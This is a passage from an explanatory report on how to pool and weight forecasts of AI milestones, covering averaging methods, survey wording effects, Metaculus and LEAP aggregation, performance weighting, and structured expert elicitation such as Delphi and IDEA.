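Suppose A spreads belief evenly over the period from 2027 to 2031, and B spreads it evenly from 2030 to 2070. An organiser can average their probabilities at each year (curve averaging) or average their years at each probability (quantile averaging). If F is a person's probability by year t, and Q is the year at which that person reaches probability p, the two pools are

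curve averaging: F(t) = ½[F_A(t) + F_B(t)]

quantile averaging: Q(p) = ½[Q_A(p) + Q_B(p)].

A is certain that the milestone will have happened by 2031 and B gives it a 2.5% chance, so the averaged curve is at 51%. It crosses 50%, its median, at 2030.9. With quantile averaging, the organiser instead averages the two median years, 2029 and 2050, to get 2039.5.

| Probability reached | A | B | Curve averaging | Quantile averaging |
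|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027.4 | 2034 | 2027.8 | 2030.7 |
| 25% | 2028 | 2040 | 2029 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2029 | 2050 | 2030.9 | 2039.5 |
| 75% | 2030 | 2060 | 2050 | 2045 |
| 90% | 2030.6 | 2066 | 2062 | 2048.3 |

Curve averaging preserves the shape of both forecasts. The pooled curve climbs quickly until 2031, when A's forecast reaches 100%, and then rises by only 1.25 percentage points a year. Quantile averaging produces a compromise that neither person believes, with the probability spread evenly from 2028.5 to 2050.5. It gives the milestone only an 11% chance of arriving by 2031, although A is certain that it will.

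Extreme answers also affect the two medians differently. If B's range ran to 2170 instead of 2070, the median from curve averaging would move only from 2030.9 to 2031.0, but the median from quantile averaging would jump to 2064.5. With curve averaging, the change appears in the upper range instead, where the 90% point would move from 2062 to 2142.

Curve averaging gives the wider range because it includes the disagreement between people. The variance of the averaged curve is

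average variance within each person's curve + variance of the people's mean years.

For A and B, the variance is 67 + 110, or about 178, so the standard deviation is 13.3 years, compared with 6.4 years under quantile averaging. The standard deviation from quantile averaging never exceeds the average of the individual forecasters' standard deviations, however far apart their answers are.

Murphy and colleagues split the total variation in LEAP's forecasts in this way and attributed about half to disagreement between people and half to uncertainty within each person's forecast. Given that split, averaging the curves would produce a standard deviation about 1.4 times as large as averaging the quantiles would, if everyone's curve had the same shape and width. As an example of the disagreement, a quarter of LEAP's experts gave AI a chance of about 81% or more of solving a Millennium Prize Problem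 by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

### Which range is better calibrated?

The right way to average forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. If A and B hold theories of AI progress that cannot both be right, curve averaging is correct, just as the mean is for a single probability. Quantile averaging would give most of the probability to years that are unlikely under both theories.

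Now suppose that all the forecasters have the same evidence and judge its uncertainty well, but personal error shifts each person's dates by a few years. Those shifts carry no information about AI, and averaging the years cancels them. Curve averaging would treat them as real uncertainty and produce a range that is too wide. This is the timidity of averages again, since curve averaging takes the mean probability for each year.

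Individuals can also be overconfident. Suppose each person's curve has a standard deviation of 5 years, and the mean years of those curves also have a standard deviation of 5 years. Quantile averaging gives a pooled standard deviation of 5 years, and curve averaging gives 7.1. Quantile averaging is calibrated if outcomes typically miss the crowd's central date by 5 years, while curve averaging is calibrated if they typically miss it by 7. An organiser who suspects that people's ranges are too narrow therefore has a reason to average curves, because the disagreement between people widens the pooled curve, partly correcting the problem.

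Resolved questions could show which description fits a crowd, but the longest-range questions have not resolved yet. Overconfident ranges are a real danger for those questions, so curve averaging is the more cautious choice, though it produces a wide range that may overstate the crowd's uncertainty.

 Its cost is a wide range that may overstate what the crowd doesn't know.

For quantities, quantile averaging also requires the organiser to choose a scale. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks a model can complete by how long a human expert would need. If one forecaster expects 2 hours and another 8, the average is 5 hours on an ordinary scale. But such figures tend to grow by doubling, and on a logarithmic scale, which counts doublings, the average is 4 hours. Curve averaging avoids the choice, because the probability of a result below 4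 hours is the same on either scale.

### Medians of curves

An organiser can also take the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. With an odd number of people, both methods give the same pooled curve. If the median year for 50% is 2040 or earlier, more than half of the crowd reach 50% by 2040, so the median probability for 2040 is at least 50%. With an even number, the results can differ, as they do for A and B, where each median is the average of two values. In a crowd of hundreds, the difference is usually small.

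Adamczewski prefers the median for this reason, though he has very low confidence that it improves on the mean. In the AI Impacts data, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it, so it gives a narrower range. This happens because opinion is split. For the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, many respondents' curves are close to 0% and many others are close to 100%. The mean curve stays between the two groups for a long time, while the median moves from one to the other within a few decades.

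### The pooling rules in use

AI Impacts averages the fitted curves, weighting all respondents equally. The 2023 curve gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. A minority of respondents with very early dates can raise the start of such a curve. Among respondents who gave a probability that machines would reach this level within ten years, the mean was 18% and the median 10%.

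Averaging the years would have failed on these data because a handful of enormous answers determines the mean. The median answer for when there would be a 50% chance of automating all tasks was 20 years away, but the mean was 1,310 years. For automating all occupations, the median was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000.

The geometric mean of odds, the safer default for a single yes-or-no question, is also hard to use here because, for almost any year, some fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and many respondents gave those answers themselves. Adamczewski replaced extreme probabilities with less extreme ones before pooling, but the result depended heavily on the limits he chose. With limits of roughly 10% and 90%, it was close to the ordinary mean.

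Metaculus pools numeric and date forecasts by averaging their curves, which is also called a mixture, and gives newer forecasts more weight. If the crowd is split, the pooled curve can have two separate steep stretches, and its median may fall in a period that few members consider likely.

For a quantity or date, LEAP usually reports the median of the panelists' 50th percentiles, and does the same for their 25th and 75th percentiles. The range between the pooled 25th and 75th percentiles describes a typical panelist's uncertainty. It doesn't necessarily contain half of the panelists' central estimates, and it leaves out much of the disagreement that a mixture of their distributions would include.

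LEAP also reports averaged distributions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists divided 100% among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, on which the writer Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. On average, the experts gave a 35% probability that AI would reach level 8 (comparable to electricity) by 2040, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Among experts who had also answered nine months earlier, 53% considered level 8 the most likely. That 53% is a share of people, not the panel's probability for level 8.

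### How the question changes the date

The format of the question can shift a pooled date by more than a decade. In the 2023 survey, people who named years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance on all tasks being automated within 17 years, while the figure for those who gave probabilities for fixed years was 34 years. Grace and colleagues had assigned the formats at random, so differences between the two groups of people are unlikely to explain the gap. They do not know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally. Their published date of 2047 therefore combines one group's estimate of about 2040 with the other's of about 2057.

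The same effect appears when the milestone is narrower. Respondents asked for the chance that machines could fully replace retail salespeople by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. But about 85% of those asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50% named 2043 or earlier.

Wording makes an even larger difference. AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asks others when machines could do so for every *occupation*. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so automating all tasks should automate all or nearly all occupations. Yet the pooled dates in the 2023 survey were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

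Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why respondents give later dates for the automation of occupations than for tasks. Only the task question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that they expect to be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases may push their dates later. Some people may also think of physical work only when they read about occupations, or may estimate when employers will adopt the machines, although the question asks when automation will be feasible.

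Adamczewski treats the two wordings as versions of one question and pools them with equal weight. His median curve reaches a probability of 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. One reason for pooling is that, of the seven publications he found that reported at least one of the two dates, six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and none gave only the later one. The objection is that if respondents understood the questions differently, the combined date answers neither. Adamczewski replies that AI Impacts already combines the fixed-year and fixed-probability formats, which raises the same difficulty.

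The pooled curve should at least appear with the range of individual answers around it. For automation by 2048, the middle half of Adamczewski's curves give probabilities from 1% to 60%. The 95% confidence band that AI Impacts draws around its mean curve is far narrower, because it measures how much the mean might change with another sample of researchers. A larger survey narrows that band even if the researchers disagree as much as before.

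AI Impacts collected a fourth round of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the new dates, shown here with those of the two earlier surveys.

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
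| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Both dates moved earlier each time, so the direction of change doesn't depend on the wording, but the dates themselves do. They were 56 years apart in the latest survey. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, about 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its sample. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they appeared, so they don't measure opinion in late 2026.

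### "Never" and conditional answers

Some people think a milestone may never happen. If C joins A and B and is certain that it won't, curve averaging still works. The pooled curve reaches 50% in 2050 and levels off at 67%, leaving a third of the probability for "never". The median year is also 2050, the middle of 2029, 2050 and never. Quantile averaging gives no answer, because C has no year to average.

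A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it cannot represent a chance that the event never happens. A respondent who must name the year by which the chance reaches 90%, but doubts it will ever get that high, can only enter a very large number. This may explain some of the answers that pushed the averages into the hundreds of thousands of years.

Another approach is to ask how likely the milestone is to happen at all, and then when it will happen if it does. LEAP did this in April and May 2026 with a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that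 such a system exists. They then gave the year they expected that agreement, assuming it happens.

The experts' median probability that the panel would agree before 2100 was 80%. Assuming it does, their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 0.8 gives the unconditional figures, so the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is 40% rather than 50%.

| Year | If it happens before 2100 | Unconditional |
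|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional median is the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. Linear interpolation between the 2050 and 2065 figures gives about 2057. Superforecasters also gave the condition an 80% probability, with a conditional median of 2047, so their unconditional probability by 2047 is about 40%.

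These figures are approximate because the Forecasting Research Institute took the median of each answer separately. Suppose three panelists give AGI before 2100 probabilities of 95%, 80% and 60%, and say that if it does arrive before 2100, the chances of it arriving by 2050 are one third, three quarters and one half. The medians are 80% and one half, which multiply to 40%. An organiser with the individual answers can avoid the error by multiplying each person's two answers before pooling them. In this example, that gives unconditional chances by 2050 of 32%, 60% and 30%, with a median of 32%.

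The AI Impacts date for all tasks is also conditional, because respondents assume no major disruption to science. If there were a 10% chance of a disruption that prevented the milestone by 2047, the 50% forecast for that year would fall to 45%. Comparing 2047 directly with LEAP's 2050 is therefore misleading, and the two questions also define the milestone differently. The AI Impacts question includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while LEAP's covers only non-physical work, allows a higher cost and depends on a later vote of its own panel.

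## Weighting forecasters by past accuracy and by recency

An organiser who knows how accurate forecasters have been and when each last answered can weight their forecasts differently. Performance weighting gives more influence to people with better records, and recency weighting gives more influence to newer forecasts.

### A weighted pool, step by step

Suppose three people forecast whether an AI model will reach some benchmark score by the end of the year. They say 40%, 20% and 5%, and their average Brier scores on earlier questions are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30.

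The organiser starts with the forecasters' past Brier scores, which should come from the same questions, because somebody who answers only easy questions can earn a good score without much skill. If people chose different questions, the organiser can compare each person's score on a question with the scores of everyone else who answered it, then average the differences across questions.

The next step is to turn scores into weights. One simple rule makes the weights inversely proportional to the Brier scores, which gives 10, 5 and 3.33, or 54.5%, 27.3% and 18.2% of the total. The weighted mean is

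0.545 × 40% + 0.273 × 20% + 0.182 × 5% = 28.2%,

compared with a plain mean of 21.7%. No theory requires this particular rule. Squaring the weights before combining would give 33.5%. The weights also work with other pools. Used on the logarithms of the odds, they raise the geometric mean of odds from 17.1% to 24.3%.

The organiser then looks at the age of each forecast. If the person who said 5% answered before a much stronger model came out, halving that person's weight raises the weighted mean to 30.5%, and dropping the forecast raises it to 33.3%.

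The last step is recalibration. If the same crowd's earlier pooled forecasts were too close to 50%, the organiser can extremize the new one, moving it further from 50%. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5 turns 30.5% into 22.5%, which almost cancels the effect of the weights. A badly chosen power can therefore reduce accuracy by more than good weights improve it.

A short formula shows when weights matter at all:

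weighted mean = plain mean + (covariance of weights and forecasts) / (average weight).

In the example, the person with the best record also gave the highest forecast, so weighting raised the pooled forecast by 6.5 points. When accurate and inaccurate people give similar forecasts, weighting by accuracy hardly changes the result, even if we know exactly who is accurate.

### Discounting old forecasts

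*The Wisdom of Timely Crowds* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Han, 2023) points out that later forecasts should usually be better because information accumulates as a question approaches its deadline. It suggests either shrinking a forecast's weight exponentially with age or keeping only the newest 20% of forecasts.

Metaculus uses a gentler rule for the Community Prediction, its main pooled forecast. It keeps each person's latest forecast and numbers these from oldest (n = 1) to newest (n = N). Forecast n gets a weight proportional to e^√n. For a yes-or-no question, the pooled forecast is the weighted median, the value with half of the total weight on each side.

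With 100 forecasters, the newest forecast has 5.4% of the weight and the oldest 50 together have less than 4%. The newest 13 have just over half, so if all 13 are above 60%, the pool will be too, whatever the other 87 are. With 1,000 forecasters, the newest forecasts that together hold half the weight number a little over 40. A large crowd's pooled forecast therefore responds to news after a fairly small share of its members have updated, but one or two outlying new forecasts can't move it far.

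These weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age, so if nobody returns to a question for a year, every weight stays the same. Metaculus now handles age separately. By default, it withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it. On a five-year question about an AI milestone, that happens after six months. Forecasters can change the percentage in their settings, and they get a reminder before the withdrawal.

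Withdrawals can change the pooled forecast even when nobody changes their mind. In an example from Metaculus, three people say 80%, 60% and 20%, and the pooled forecast is 60%. When the person who said 60% withdraws, the pooled forecast falls to 50%.

In *Kairosis*, Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024) estimate when the crowd last changed its mind, rather than discounting old forecasts at a fixed rate whether or not anything has happened. They divide the probability scale into five equal bins and count the forecasts in each. For every past moment t, they calculate how well the counts fit the assumption that forecasts follow one pattern before t and another after it. They multiply the result by p(1 − p)^(N − t), where N is the number of forecasts so far and p is the chance that important news arrives between one forecast and the next. After rescaling, this gives the probability that the latest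 change happened at t.

A forecast's weight is the probability that it was made after the latest change. Hassoun and colleagues set p, the probability of a change between one forecast and the next, at 0.1. If the forecasts show no clear change, a forecast with ten newer ones after it has about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the newest one's weight. If they show an obvious change, forecasts from before it get almost no weight.

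Hassoun and colleagues illustrate the method with a 2017 Metaculus question about whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019. A burst of forecasts in August 2017 raised the crowd's forecast, and the method sharply reduced the weight of all earlier forecasts. They report better results than standard methods across 650 Metaculus questions.

Forecasts of a benchmark could jump in the same way after the release of a surprisingly strong AI model or after a popular newsletter sends a few dozen like-minded readers to the question. The data don't identify individual forecasters, so the method cannot distinguish people who changed their minds from new forecasters who think differently.

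### Does a good record improve the pool?

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, describe growing evidence that people with accurate records tend to stay accurate, and Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, call past accuracy the best predictor of future accuracy. Weighting by accuracy may still not improve a pool, because the organiser has to estimate the weights from limited data.

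The best-known success is the Good Judgment Project, whose algorithm gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, then recalibrated the result. Penn Almanac's *Prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets* quotes Pavel Atanasov, one of the researchers, as saying that the weights also reflected people's "behavioral patterns". *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* compares the project's polls with a prediction market over two seasons of its tournament. The plain mean of the poll forecasts was less accurate than the market prices, but forecasts from people working in teams were more accurate than the market after the researchers weighted them by recency and past accuracy and recalibrated the result. The advantage was greatest in the early stages of questions that stayed open for a long time.

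The comparison left out the superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, so the improvement did not depend on them. But the comparison tested the three adjustments together, and the earlier evidence on extremizing suggests that recalibration alone could account for a good part of the gain.

Alongside its Community Prediction, Metaculus ran a similar algorithm called the Metaculus Prediction, which weighted people by a reputation score and extremized the result. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, an analysis by a Metaculus employee, explains that new users started with a reputation score of −0.5. Each time a question settled, the score moved according to how many points the person had earned compared with others on that question. People who joined a question late usually earned fewer points, so the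 score reflected when and how often people took part as well as how accurate they were.

The Metaculus Prediction had only a small advantage over the simpler Community Prediction. For questions that settled in 2021, Metaculus gives Brier scores of 0.107 and 0.108 respectively. Sevilla's critic, who had compared pooling formulas on 847 questions, found that the Metaculus Prediction did best over the whole period but had recently fallen behind. Metaculus deprecated it in November 2024. Its past values are still visible in the Aggregation Explorer, but the forecast visitors now see does not take forecasters' track records into account.

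The employee's analysis also tested the cruder approach of keeping only the forecasters with the highest reputations. On up to 1,033 yes-or-no questions with at least 50 forecasters each, it compared the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 forecasters by reputation with everybody else and with the whole crowd. It combined each group's forecasts using Metaculus's recency-weighted median.

The five best forecasters did worse than the rest of the crowd, while the best 20 or 30 did better, but only on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters. No selected group clearly beat the whole crowd. Removing the forecasters with the lowest reputations also made the pooled forecast slightly worse, perhaps because many of them were new rather than unskilled.

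A large crowd has an advantage in this test that is unrelated to skill, because 200 people together update more often than ten. The scores cover the whole time a question is open, so the small group's forecasts may have been older. A reader's comment under *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best* also mentions a 2014 analysis of 90 data sets in which small, selected crowds did slightly better than whole crowds.

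Weights that should help in theory are often so noisy or biased in practice that equal weights do better. Statisticians call this general problem the forecast combination puzzle.

### Weighting by contribution

A person's own score is also a poor guide to what that person adds to a group. Suppose four people say 80% on each of two questions, a fifth says 10% on both, and only one of the two events happens. The four each average a Brier score of 0.34 (lower is better), and the fifth averages 0.41. Yet the mean forecast of all five scores 0.276, better than the 0.34 for the mean of the four, because the fifth person's errors run in the opposite direction and offset part of the group's.

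Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, base weights on this idea. They calculate the crowd's score with and without each person and call the difference that person's contribution. They then remove people whose contribution is negative and weight the others by their contributions. In the example, the fifth person contributes +0.064. The other four each contribute −0.010, because the group would do slightly better with one fewer person saying 80%.

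Budescu and Chen tested contribution weights, which are based on how much each person improves the crowd's forecast, on 1,233 people's forecasts of almost 200 current events. These weights did better than equal weights and weights based on each person's own scores. The method is attractive for AI questions because it rewards useful disagreement, and many forecasters share a view of where the technology is heading.

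Weighting forecasters by their contribution to the crowd's accuracy requires a long record. In a crowd of 400, one person changes the mean by at most a quarter of a percentage point, so each contribution is tiny. A person can also earn a positive contribution simply by disagreeing with the crowd in a year when the crowd is wrong.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke developed another weighting method, the classical model, for panels of experts who estimate quantities. The organiser mixes the real questions with seed questions from the same field whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. The experts usually give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each question.

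These three figures divide the possible values into four ranges, which should contain the actual answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With s₁ to s₄ for the shares of N seed answers that fell in each range, and p₁ to p₄ for the expected shares, the model calculates

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

The calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value at least this large. Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions. For the first expert, the correct answers fall in the four ranges 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, so the formula gives 0.89 and the calibration score is 0.83. The second expert's ranges are too narrow, and the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so the formula gives 15.0 and the calibration score is 0.002.

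The model weights each expert by multiplying their calibration score by an information score, which is higher for experts whose ranges are narrow compared with a broad reference range. Without the information score, an expert could do well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Calibration still has much more effect on the weights. The better calibrated expert would get about 150 times as much weight as the overconfident expert, even if the overconfident expert's information score were three times as high. Experts below a minimum calibration score get no weight. The organiser then averages the experts' curves using these weights.

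The fair test of performance weights is to calculate them from some seed questions and apply them to others. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) summarise such studies in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* and report that performance weights led to better calibrated, more accurate and more informative pools than equal weights. All of that evidence is from estimates of quantities. Hanea and colleagues note that organisers need many more seed questions for yes-or-no questions, because calibration and accuracy measured from single probabilities are unstable.

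The method suits a question about next year's benchmark score better than one about whether a particular AI accident will happen. An organiser could use recent benchmark results as seed questions for the next set. But the tests don't show that an expert who is well calibrated about benchmark results will be well calibrated about something decades away.

### Weights from reasoning and engagement

If there are too few seed questions, or experts find them too tedious, an organiser can look for other signs of skill. Hanea and colleagues compared 21 pooling methods, many of which gave extra weight to people who listed more reasons, wrote longer comments, changed their answers after discussion, used precise numbers such as 63% instead of 65%, or set narrow ranges around their forecasts.

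Hanea and colleagues could apply all 21 methods to only one of their three data sets, because the other two lacked enough detail. In that set, 25 people, mostly postgraduates and early-career researchers, judged whether 25 findings in social and behavioural science would replicate. The other two sets, with 155 and 304 events, came from the geopolitical tournament that the Good Judgment Project won.

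In the data on scientific findings, people who gave more distinct reasons had been more accurate on average, but weighting by reasons produced a worse Brier score than most other methods. The participants met in person, so they may have given many of their reasons aloud without writing them down. Weighting by the width of people's ranges did better, and four of the five methods with the best Brier scores used width in some form. Giving more weight to people who changed their answers produced the best result on one measure of discrimination and some of the worst on all the other measures.

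The best method overall extremized the unweighted mean, in one data set so strongly that a mean of 30% became about 6%. The test favoured extremizing because Hanea and colleagues chose its strength using the known outcomes, and because the unweighted mean was on the correct side of 50% more than 84% of the time.

The differences between methods were small. Brier scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.15 for the scientific findings, from 0.09 to 0.10 in one tournament set and from 0.06 to 0.08 in the other. Most methods beat the plain mean and the median, but Hanea and colleagues consider none of the results conclusive and doubt that the gains justify asking experts to take a quiz or provide other extra information.

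### How much a short record shows

Few people have a long record on AI questions. Suppose Alice and Bob both answer 20 unrelated questions, each about an event with a true chance of 30%. Alice always forecasts 30% and Bob always forecasts 45%. Alice's expected Brier score is 0.21 and Bob's is 0.2325.

Luck can easily hide that difference. If four of the 20 events happen, Alice's average is 0.17, and if eight happen, it is 0.25. Bob scores better than Alice whenever eight or more of the events happen, so an organiser who gives more weight to the person with the better score has a 23% chance of favouring the worse forecaster. With 100 questions, that chance is about 5%.

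AI questions are usually related, so one strong model improves the scores of everyone who expected fast progress on several questions at once. If the difference between two forecasters' scores has a correlation of 0.2 from one question to another, 20 questions provide only as much information as about four unrelated ones (20/(1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 4.2).

The usual remedy is to pull each score towards the crowd's average:

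adjusted score = (n × own average + k × crowd average) / (n + k),

where n is the number of questions the person has answered. The best k is the variance that luck adds on a single question divided by the variance of real skill between people. In the example, luck changes the gap between Alice and Bob by a standard deviation of 0.14 per question. If real skill varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.02, k is about 47. Someone who averages 0.10 over 20 questions, in a crowd that averages 0.20, then has an adjusted score of 0.17. Under the inverse rule, that person gets only about 18% more weight than an average member, instead of twice as much.

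Metaculus's results on AI questions look more encouraging. *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* gives average Brier scores over the life of the questions.

| Questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.127 | 0.122 |
| AI categories | 0.210 | 0.160 |

The Metaculus Prediction's score was 4% better on all questions and 24% better on AI questions. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* likewise notes that the two forecasts differed little overall but that the gap could be large in categories such as AI. Weighting by reputation may be more useful on AI questions, perhaps because casual visitors are more likely to overreact to news. But the Metaculus Prediction also extremized its forecasts, and a few related outcomes could produce a gap this large by chance.

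An organiser could instead use people's records on other subjects, where many more questions have settled. This assumes that skill at forecasting elections or inflation carries over to AI. In the data on scientific findings, Hanea and colleagues found only a weak correlation between accuracy and scores on a quiz about statistics and research methods, although the quiz tested knowledge rather than forecasting.

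Weighting forecasters is harder still for long-run risks, because nobody will know for decades who was right. In the XPT, people's accuracy on short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with their forecasts of long-run risk, so weights based on that accuracy would hardly change the pooled forecast. Suppose the correlation between weights and forecasts is 0.05, the weights have a standard deviation of half their mean, and the forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The weighted mean then differs from the unweighted mean by 0.05 × 0.5 × 20, or half a percentage point.

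The finding does not show whether people who forecast short-run questions well also forecast long-run ones well. They might, but they disagree with one another about long-run risk as much as everyone else does, so an organiser cannot use their short-run record to decide whether the higher or the lower forecasts deserve more trust.

### Weights that need no outcomes

Some methods use people's beliefs about other people's answers to identify skill. Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed the best known one, the "surprisingly popular" rule. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. The rule picks the answer that is more common than people predicted.

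Suppose an organiser asks whether an AI company has already trained a model that can do a certain task. In the crowd, 65% say no and 35% say yes, but on average people predicted that 80% would say no. The rule chooses yes because 35% of people gave that answer, more than the 20% expected. The reasoning is that people who know about the model expect to be outnumbered because they know most others have not heard of it, while people who have not heard of it expect nearly everyone to agree with them.

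The rule has a simple mathematical basis. Let a be the share of people who would say yes if yes is correct, and b the share who would say yes if no is correct, with a greater than b. Someone who gives yes a probability of q expects a share of

qa + (1 − q)b,

which is always less than a unless that person is certain. So if yes is correct, the actual share will be higher than the average prediction. The same argument works for no.

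The surprisingly popular rule assumes that people know how opinion would divide under each possible answer, which is doubtful for a new subject. If 15% of a crowd believe a false rumour about an AI company and everyone else has never heard it, the rumour will be surprisingly popular and the rule will choose it. If the whole crowd shares a mistake and predicts that others share it too, the rule can't detect the mistake. The rule also picks an answer rather than a probability, and even well-informed people don't yet know the answer to a question about 2040.

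An organiser can also give more weight to people who correctly predict the group's average forecast. Hanea and colleagues describe this approach as promising for groups that discuss their forecasts. The idea is that people who understand what others think, and why, will judge the question better. But such weights may also favour people who merely know the prevailing opinion, including those who share it.

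Reciprocal scoring applies a similar idea to rewards. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups that do not communicate, and pays each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. The scores are available immediately, even if the question will not resolve until 2100. They can be used to motivate effort or to weight forecasters in a pool. The XPT's bonuses for predicting other participants' forecasts used the same principle.

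When a squared-error score compares your forecast with another group's median, your best report is the expected value of that median. If you believe the other group is careful and has much the same evidence as you, that value is close to your own honest forecast. Thinking harder about the question then improves your score, because the other group is thinking about it too.

A problem arises when you know something the others don't. Suppose the usual estimate of some AI risk is 5%, but you find evidence that raises your forecast to 30%. If you expect the other group to miss that evidence, you maximize your reward by reporting about 5%. If everybody reasons this way, both groups report 5% and score almost perfectly, even if several people in each group believe the risk is higher.

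Choosing skilled forecasters and giving both groups the same evidence reduces the problem, because each person then has more reason to expect the others to notice what matters. Some of the problem remains because the reward still depends on agreement. On long-run AI risk, the method therefore works best for encouraging people to study evidence that both groups can find, and worst for identifying someone who has seen something new.

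## Structured elicitation from panels

Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for questioning a panel, usually in rounds with feedback or discussion in between. Before the organiser pools their answers, forecasters can correct misreadings of the question and share evidence that the others haven't seen. A pooling formula takes the answers as they are, so it can't detect either problem.

Panelists who have seen one another's answers may start to make the same mistakes, and pooling doesn't remove shared errors. In most procedures, everyone therefore gives a private answer before seeing anyone else's.

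### Delphi

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the usual steps. The experts read the same briefing, and each gives an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the estimates, the main disagreements and the reasons behind the outlying estimates. The experts revise their estimates, and the cycle repeats until the estimates settle.

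The shared briefing reduces differences that arise only because some people have seen more data. Private first answers stop the first speaker from setting the range for everyone else. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to a famous colleague and easier to change one's mind. Written reasons let one person with unusual evidence persuade the others, whereas a median of the first answers would hardly reflect that person's view. But the summary also shows people how far they are from the middle, and some may move towards it without learning anything.

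A three-round study typically takes three to four months, and experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Estimates about AI can go out of date if companies release stronger models between the first round and the last.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a recent example, describes three rounds of elicitation with 272 experts between September and November 2025. Among other things, the experts rated vulnerability to AI risks and responsibility for them on five-point scales. Between rounds, they saw histograms of the ratings and one another's anonymous comments. The researchers counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it.

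Such ratings help to rank priorities but don't give the probability of any event. The researchers pre-filled the later rounds with each person's earlier answers. This saved time but made it easiest to leave an answer unchanged, so an unchanged rating is weak evidence that the expert reconsidered it.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a shorter version of Delphi with open discussion. As Hanea and colleagues describe it, people first research the question alone and give a private estimate with reasons. They then see a plot of everyone's estimates, discuss the differences and consider why the opposite of their own view might be true. Afterwards, each person gives a second private estimate, and the organiser pools the second estimates with a formula, most often the plain mean.

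The experts don't have to agree. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which applies the protocol to AI, lets them keep their first estimates if the discussion doesn't change their minds. The discussion is for clarifying ambiguous wording, sharing evidence and testing arguments. If the organiser required a consensus, the most stubborn or confident person could decide the result.

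For each question, experts give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. Suppose an expert gives limits of 30% and 60% and a best estimate of 40%, with 60% confidence in the range. To compare this range with other experts' ranges, the organiser can stretch it to a common confidence of 90%. This multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each limit by 90/60, or 1.5, so the range becomes 25% to 70%.

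People asked for a 90% range tend to make it too narrow. Letting them choose the limits first and then say how sure they are of the range is meant to reduce that overconfidence. Thinking about both limits may also improve the best estimate by making people look for reasons on each side, though Hanea and colleagues note that this benefit needs more research. They also report a criticism of putting ranges around the probability of a one-off event. Such an event either happens or doesn't, so no observed frequency can show whether 30% to 60% was a good range.

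### What discussion does to the spread

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, tested the protocol in a two-hour online workshop. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with an AI model's help. The experts started from a 25% chance without AI. They then estimated the chance for each of five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking challenges, assuming that task was the hardest the model could solve.

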